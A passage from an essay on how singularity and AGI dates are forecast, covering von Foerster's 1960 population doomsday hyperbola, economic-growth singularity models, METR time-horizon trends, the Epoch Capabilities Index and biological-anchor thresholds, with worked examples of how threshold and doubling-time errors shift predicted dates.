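Allen and Greaves were wrong about what progress would require. AI companies built today's systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed theory of the brain. This is the third route, creating something from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had thought unlikely to advance quickly. Systems built this way now write most of the code at leading AI companies and have solved a Millennium Problem. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI developers largely avoided it. Kurzweil was also wrong about the route. In 2005 he called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists still don't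 have them.

Allen also offered a test that people could pass but AI could not, which was to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion of the article, one commenter guessed that by the time AI could make that inference, human-level AI would probably be close. Ordinary chatbots now make that inference easily. Allen and Greaves's forecast that no singularity will come by 2045 is still unresolved, but they based it partly on limits that AI has since passed.

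Naam expected little work on "strong AI", meaning AI with a mind like a person's, because he thought companies had no reason to pay for it. Several of the world's richest companies now openly pursue AGI. But his reasoning was mainly about sentience. He thought customers would want an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions but had no will of its own. AI agents now do much of what he described, though how capable they are is a separate question from whether any of them is sentient.

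Novella's forecast is too recent to judge. In March 2024 he highly doubted Goertzel's prediction that AGI would arrive in three to eight years (2027 to 2032), and guessed 20 to 30 years instead.

Kelly qualified his position after a reader of the 2026 repost objected that a sudden change in how the world works does not depend on the shape of a growth curve. He agreed, admitted that he had conflated such a change with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that one could come "any day now".

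## Growth curves that do reach infinity on a date

An exponential curve has no special date, but a hyperbolic one does. Suppose a quantity N follows the formula

N = C / (tc − t)^k

where t is the date and C, k and tc are constants, with C and k positive. As t approaches tc, the denominator shrinks toward zero and N grows without limit, just as 1/x does near x = 0. If something that matters for the singularity grew like this, a forecaster could work out tc from past measurements without choosing a threshold.

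### Reading the remaining time from the growth rate

The rate of change of this formula is dN/dt = k × N / (tc − t). Dividing by N gives the growth rate r = k / (tc − t), and turning that around gives the remaining time:

tc − t = k / r

The table shows a quantity with C = 100 and k = 1.

| Years until tc | Size | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 50 years |
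| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 years |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 years |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 5 years |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 6 months |

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years (50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100). The doubling time in Kurzweil's double exponential also shrinks, but too slowly to fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Its later doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these times grows without limit.

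On a true hyperbola, people can tell from the growth rate how near the date is. If k is 1 and the quantity is growing at 4% a year, 25 years remain. Ten years later, the growth rate will be 6.7% and 15 years will remain.

The rule produces a number for anything that grows, however, even if the growth isn't hyperbolic. Money that earns a steady 4% is always "25 years" from infinity by this rule and never gets there. To tell whether a curve is heading for infinity on a date, one has to track how k/r changes. It falls by one year per year on a hyperbola, stays the same on an exponential, and rises if the growth rate is falling.

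### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbola of this kind describes world population. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, fitted it to one to two thousand years of population estimates. The date in the title is when the fitted curve reaches infinity.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" starts from the usual view that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers level off in an S-curve. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population may be better at overcoming the dangers of its environment. The paper therefore assumes that the growth rate per person rises with population size N, in proportion to N^(1/k). A population that grows this way follows a hyperbola.

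To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%, a close fit for data spanning two millennia. With k so near 1, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people.

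The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November 2026. Its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so the data could not single out a day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says the choice of November 13 "was a joke" because it was von Foerster's birthday.

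The 5.5 years covers only the uncertainty in fitting the curve. It assumes that population would keep following the formula, which was the most doubtful part. Von Foerster and colleagues defended this assumption by noting that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the 4% refers to time, and under the formula population doubles infinitely many times between 1960 and 2026, compared with only about five times in the previous two thousand years.

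Extended into the past, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors reported this result themselves, with evident amusement.

### How long population followed the curve

The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the equation's predictions looked remarkably accurate until about 1993. According to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), the equation did better than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and it appeared in textbooks and before a Canadian parliamentary committee.

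The table compares the formula with the actual population. The 1974 figure comes from the mathematician Hart's *News just in* (2026), the November 2022 figure from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, and the July 2026 figure from Statistics Times' *World population*.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 2016 | 17 billion | About 7.5 billion |
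| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula's curve was slightly below the actual population curve in 1974. The two curves crossed around 1993, and after that the formula's rose much faster. By 2016, ten years before the supposed doomsday, the formula gave more than twice the actual population.

*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied a doubling time of about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Actual doubling times had stopped shrinking long before then. As Hart reports, population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion and 48 years to reach 4 billion. The next doubling, to 8 billion, also took 48 years, whereas the curve implied about 23.

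The slowdown was visible in growth rates before it was visible in the totals. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at over 2% a year, and by 2020 the rate was below 1%. The acceleration that the formula depended on therefore ended three years after the article appeared. The total still looked about right for another thirty years, so someone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the predicted doomsday date still held.

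### A singularity that moves away

With k = 0.99, the k/r rule gives how far away the population singularity would be at each date if growth followed the hyperbola again from then on. The growth rates for 1963, 2026 and 2046 come from Statistics Times, and the rate for the start of the 2000s comes from DataReportal. Both sources use United Nations data.

| Year | Growth rate | Implied remaining time (k/r) | Implied date |
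|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.28% | 43 years | 2006 |
| About 2000 | 1.2% | 83 years | About 2083 |
| 2026 | 0.83% | 119 years | 2145 |
| 2046 (projected) | 0.5% | 198 years | 2244 |
| Mid-2080s (projected) | 0% | No end | Never |

In 1960, the fitted formula put the singularity 67 years away. If population had stayed on that hyperbola, less than a year would have been left at the start of 2026. Instead, population growth in 2026 implies a wait of 119 years, which puts the singularity more than a century later than the original date.

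In 2016, the population singularity was ten years closer than in 2006 if measured by the date in the article's title. Measured by population growth rates, it was farther away, because the time remaining implied by those rates had been increasing for half a century. Over the next twenty years, if the projection holds, that time will grow by about four years for every year that passes.

This effect arose because people had fewer children and the process that was supposed to produce the singularity weakened. When forecasters simply wait for an event, their expected date moves later even if nothing else changes, because they rule out the early dates as those pass.

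The distance, k/r, will eventually have no usable value, because world population is expected to peak. The United Nations (2024) expected a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, when r reaches zero and k/r becomes infinite. The peak may come sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at 9 billion people in 2056, in a study that the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reported in August. After the peak, r is negative, so the rule would place the singularity in the past, which is meaningless.

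None of the dates in the table is a forecast, least of all 2145, because nobody expects population growth to start speeding up again in 2026 and follow a hyperbola for 119 years.

### Whether the authors meant it

Several people published reflections as the day approached, and they disagreed about what kind of claim the 1960 article had made. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) responds to Javier Birchenall's piece in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha says Birchenall does justice to the model's originality, early success and final failure, but misses that the article was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, who he says wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system's rules stay the same, and to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits forced them to.

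MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less certain. In von Foerster's papers, he found that the authors had first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death, before they settled on the funnier image of people being squeezed to death. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted to a joke in public. He wrote spirited replies to his critics in *Science*, including a withering one that he hurriedly revised when the letter it answered turned out to be a joke. He never wrote about population again. It is hard to tell from this record whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, although MacEachern told Gibbs that he doesn't think the authors really believed humanity would end on that day.

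The article's wording mostly supports Rocha. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity only if it keeps growing as it has for the past two thousand years. The last part proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. But readers had some reason to take the date as a forecast, because von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and called the control mechanism extraordinarily difficult to establish.

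Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, since in it more people always means faster growth, but the article recommended that people have fewer children. Fertility has since fallen close to the article's target without any central control. Hart gives the average as five children per woman in 1960 and 2.2 now, and births per thousand people have halved from 32 to 16.

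The conditional reading is also the only one that makes mathematical sense, because the number of people cannot become infinite. A population growing along a hyperbola must leave it before tc, but the formula does not show how. Growth that ends in a sudden transformation and growth that ends because families get smaller can follow the same curve until shortly before the break.

### More people, more ideas

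Von Foerster's equation assumed that more people means faster growth but did not explain the connection in any detail. The economist Michael Kremer did so in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). One person's invention can be useful to everyone, so if each person is equally likely to have a good idea, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. In a poor farming society, better technology mainly leads to more surviving children instead of higher incomes, so population rises along with technology. The growth rate of the population P is then proportional to P itself:

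dP/dt = c × P², which gives P = 1 / (c × (tc − t))

This is the doomsday formula with k = 1. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in line with population for most of that time.

Kremer also tested this idea in a way that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster in isolation. By about 1500, when Europeans reconnected them, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order of size. The ranking fits the prediction, but there were only a handful of regions, and they differed in other ways too, such as in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

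In Kremer's model, population never becomes infinite, because he assumed that once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children as they get richer. The model therefore explains both the long acceleration and its end.

### Dates from economic output

Since better technology now mainly makes people richer instead of more numerous, one could expect hyperbolic growth to continue in economic output after it has ended in population. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001) that population and output had each grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, and that both were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

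Like von Foerster, they didn't expect an actual infinity. They took the date to mark an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, and they saw the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as a sign that the change had already begun. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a slowdown would support it as well as the acceleration that the curve predicts.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, treats the date of the singularity as a probability distribution. Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the expected growth rate depends on the size of the economy, but random shocks, each independent of earlier ones, push output above or below its expected path. Running the model many times gives different dates for the singularity, with a median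 of 2047.

The k/r rule shows how much that median depends on the distant past. In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so k is about 1/0.55, or 1.8. For a singularity to be 28 years away, the economy in 2019 would have needed to grow at about 6.5% a year. It was growing at about 3%, which puts the singularity 60 years away, near 2079. The model gives an earlier date because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone. It treats the slower growth of recent decades as random and temporary, but the slowdown could be lasting.

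Roodman took the 2047 result to mean that the world economy is less stable over the long run than steady 3% growth suggests. In his view, the economy could take off or, once the model includes the depletion of natural resources, collapse. He did not present 2047 as a forecast of infinite output.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked what recent economic data should look like if computers were about to cause runaway growth, rather than fitting a curve to ancient history. His answer depends on how easily information and machines can replace other inputs, above all human labor. If they can do so easily, the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise toward 100%, productivity growth should speed up, and investment should shift toward information technology.

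Five of Nordhaus's seven tests came out negative. The other two had the right sign, but extending those trends still put the singularity roughly a century away. He concluded that it was not near. His approach was better than fitting a curve to 12,000 years of output, because he tested for the mechanism itself using well-measured economic data. But his data came from before today's AI systems, and shares of national income change slowly, so they might not show a sudden replacement of labor until it was well under way.

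### Old data and a broken loop

All the hyperbolic fits rely on figures for the ancient world that are largely guesses. There are no censuses from 5000 BC, so historians infer populations from farmland, settlements and assumed growth rates. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these figures are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. A few separate jumps in the growth rate fit the same history about as well, with slow growth among foragers, faster growth after farming spread and much faster growth after the Industrial Revolution. If growth is roughly exponential between jumps, there is no tc to calculate, and past growth gives little idea of when the next jump will come.

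The more serious objection is that since about 1960, the period with the best data, population growth has slowed and the growth of world output has not sped up. Kremer's explanation for the earlier acceleration also explains why it stopped. More people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. Ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people, because people now have fewer children as they get richer.

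AI could supply the missing step, as Scott Alexander argued in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (audio version by the SSC Podcast, 2019). He labeled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A company can't use its profits to create more human researchers, but it can buy more computers. If AI can do research, wealth can again produce more researchers, and much faster than by raising children.

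In Kremer's model, a constant number of researchers improves technology at a constant percentage rate, so technology grows exponentially. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the level of technology, the growth rate rises too, and the curve is again a hyperbola. Whether this happens depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which is also central to feedback within AI research.

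The reply is reasonable, and it weakens the slowdown since 1960 as evidence against a singularity. But it also weakens the dates. If AI workers restart the loop, the new curve will depend on how much those workers cost and how much they can do, and neither can be worked out from the history of human population. The years 2026, 2047 and 2052 all come from the old loop. It is a coincidence that some people announced a singularity in the same year that von Foerster's formula became infinite, since his formula was about the number of human beings.

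If hyperbolic growth restarted, it would be visible in the economy because world output would grow faster each year than the year before, apart from ordinary booms and recessions, and k/r would start falling. With Roodman's k of 1.8, growth of 3% a year implies 60 years until the singularity, 6% implies 30, and 18% implies ten.

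## Measured trends with an unknown threshold

A more direct way to date an AI milestone is to measure how good AI is, estimate the level the milestone requires, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Kurzweil did this with computing power per dollar. Forecasters now have measures of what AI systems can do, and some of these double several times a year. Nobody knows the required level on these measures either, but when the trend is fast, even a huge error in the level changes the date by only a few years.

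### What a wrong threshold costs

Suppose a quantity is at level x today and doubles every d months. It reaches the threshold L after log₂(L/x) doublings, so the remaining time in months is

d × log₂(L / x)

If the true threshold is f times as high as the forecaster assumed, the quantity needs another log₂ f doublings, and the date moves later by

d × log₂ f

A threshold that is too high by the same factor makes the date too late by the same amount.

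| Error in the threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 6 months | 11 months | 3 years |
| Factor of 10 | 13 months | 23 months | 7 years |
| Factor of 1,000 | 40 months | 70 months | 20 years |
| Factor of 1,000,000 | 80 months | 12 years | 40 years |

This is the best reply to the claim that nobody can judge how near the singularity is because its onset is unknown. On a trend that doubles every four months, a thousandfold error in the threshold changes the estimated date by a little over three years. But the reply doesn't support the argument from elapsed time, because x and d have to come from measurements of AI.

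The wait depends on the threshold L and today's level x only through the ratio L/x, so mismeasuring today's level by some factor shifts the predicted date as much as misjudging the threshold by the same factor. An error in the doubling time d changes the whole wait proportionally. If d is seven months instead of four, every future level on the trend takes 75% longer to reach.

### How METR measures time horizons

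The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which describes an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The length is the time that skilled people need, not the time the AI takes. The method, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

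1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Each AI attempts every task six times.
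4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the AI has to succeed more often.

An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success on any particular two-hour task may not be 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were new to each task, so "two hours" means two hours for a new hire, and someone who already knew the project might need less.

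In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, in under five years AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate was four months.

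As horizons grew, METR ran short of tasks that were long enough, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that only 19 of the tasks took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since updated METR's measurements.

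The trend's growth rate is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

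### From a horizon to a date

To calculate a date, a forecaster needs a current level. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026, reconstructed from their scores on other benchmarks. He doesn't believe that this figure describes real work, but it is what the trend implies. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours gives these dates:

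| Threshold for the 80% horizon | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 1 working year | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3 working years | April 2029 | March 2031 |
| 1,000 working years | January 2032 | February 2036 |

The highest threshold is 12,000 times the lowest, yet with four-month doublings the dates are only four and a half years apart.

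The AI Futures Project changed its threshold in April 2026. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, required an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the formula, that brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by about a year and a half in the same update, and much of the rest presumably came from cutting his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He clearly didn't know the threshold very well if one new model led him to lower it by two thirds, but on this trend even an error that large moves the date by only months.

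In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon did. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up as computing power and algorithms improved, and the predictions depended heavily on the answer. The update therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

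The simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028.

The threshold is easier to estimate here. Using the threshold of 32 from the group's full model instead of 20 would delay the date by only three or four months. But the present level is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees gave figures averaging 4 in a survey. The model gives April 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. Better evidence about present uplift would therefore narrow the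 forecast more than better evidence about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) deals with the related question of how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three measures were independent, because the same people chose the inputs and all three measures track the same few companies.

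The three also disagreed with one another about the later dates:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland gives a 10% chance of a date after 2070. Uncertainty about the threshold could not produce that chance if the trend kept doubling every four months, because forty more years would add 120 doublings. The possible delay must come from the trend slowing down or from the threshold not being on the scale at all.

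### If the trend bends

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejects an S-curve because time horizons have shown no sign of leveling off. They could still level off later, as any exponential trend could.

Even a gradual change in speed can matter more than the threshold. The table starts from Naam's 26.7 hours and assumes the next doubling takes about four months.

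| Later doublings | Wait for a horizon of 1 year | Wait for a horizon of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the one before | 19 months | 33 months |
| All take the same time | 25 months | 65 months |
| Each takes 10% more time than the one before | 32 months | 147 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the curve behaves like a hyperbola and reaches infinity after 40 months, so the threshold hardly matters. If each doubling takes longer, a thousandfold error in the threshold shifts the date by nearly ten years instead of 40 months. The reply to the objection that the onset is unknown is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the trend will stay fast.

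Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the easy stretch inflates the past trend more than it casts doubt on the next few doublings. For tasks much longer than those in the data, the relationship between length and difficulty is unknown.

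### If no horizon is long enough

An AI may not need a one-year horizon to do a year's work. Cotra points out that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they nearly always divide a project that takes years. She suspects that many long software projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. In the extreme case, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage one another and complete projects of any size. Their horizon would then jump from weeks to infinity, passing the one-year and three-year thresholds at the same time.

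Cotra thinks splitting up a long project probably won't fully work, because the people working on it benefit from understanding the whole. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough that workers could do their parts without that understanding might itself take two months.

Conversely, an AI might complete well-specified tasks of any length and still be unable to decide which task is worth doing. A company that dismissed its engineers would then have nobody to make those decisions, so no finite horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to an automated coder. In the formula, f would be infinite, and a fast trend couldn't make up for that. The forecaster would have to measure judgment separately.

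### Tidy tasks and real work

Tasks that a program can score are unusually tidy, and AI does best on tidy tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that AI's 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about 4 and thinks one well above 100 is plausible. On such tasks, an AI can write tests and keep improving its program until the program passes them, so a single mistake rarely ruins the work.

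The author tried this on two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work each. The AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, although the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

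The author thinks AI time horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks chosen at random inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 17 months of progress and a factor of 3 to about 6 months. The same AI's position on the trend can therefore differ by almost two years depending on the kind of work.

Naam finds a much larger gap. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

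If the threshold referred to real work, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a predicted date by about 20 months. But the threshold may already include a margin for part of the gap. Few software engineers have tasks that last a year, so requiring a one-year horizon makes most sense as a way to allow for the difference between tidy tasks and real ones. Anyone who keeps that threshold and also starts from the 12-minute figure is probably counting the difference twice. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of real tasks of every length were impossible, an otherwise perfect AI would never succeed on more than 80% of them.

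Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, the horizon for real work takes longer to double than the horizon on benchmarks, which lengthens the whole wait. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend, but if several companies published such data for a few years, it would be better evidence than any benchmark.

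The Redwood post gives a reason the gap might grow. Its author thinks judgment improves substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks, because companies find it harder to train AI where they can't easily check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models recently designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

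### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can combine many sets of tasks instead of relying on one. The best models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines the results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places other models relative to these.

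Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The record was about 137 then and about 162 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI led the index, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The scores are not exact, and the 90% interval for a leading model from April 2026 was about six points wide.

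A higher score is good evidence that a model is better across the benchmarks as a whole, but it doesn't show how many times better. The index has risen in a nearly straight line, while time horizons for many of the same models have grown exponentially. No one has shown that a particular score corresponds to an automated coder or a singularity. At the recent pace, every 14 points of error in a guess at that score would make the predicted date wrong by a year.

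This trend has already sped up once. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

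An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. Lee scored the subjects separately in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index at the time with 166, scoring 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A high score doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

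### Thresholds taken from the brain

Before AI could do long tasks, forecasters looked for a threshold in biology. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted these two figures and several estimates between them, mostly for training a neural network comparable to a brain. She also estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for the computation, which gave a median of about 2050.

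The highest threshold is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, or 56 doublings. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together, these would double the effective computing a dollar buys about every 15 months. Without any growth in spending, it would take about 70 years to get from the lowest threshold to the highest, so not knowing the threshold leaves the date uncertain by decades.

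Later measurements showed that Cotra had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same two thresholds are only about 30 years apart, and all the dates between them come much sooner.

The thresholds were doubtful too. Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much an AI needs, because the two use computation differently. The lowest threshold, the computation a brain performs in thirty years, was too low if taken literally. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did not transform the economy, although training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, twenty times that threshold.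 Cotra had expected this and gave most weight to higher figures.

### When several thresholds have to be met

Some definitions require several things, so the milestone is reached only when the last of them arrives. If AI can write all software in 2028 but the definition also requires robots that arrive in 2045, the milestone is reached in 2045, however fast the software improved.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this kind of definition in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than human labor costs. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of meeting each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

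| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
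| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The list is useful because it shows each requirement separately, which a single date does not, and because anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and recalculate.

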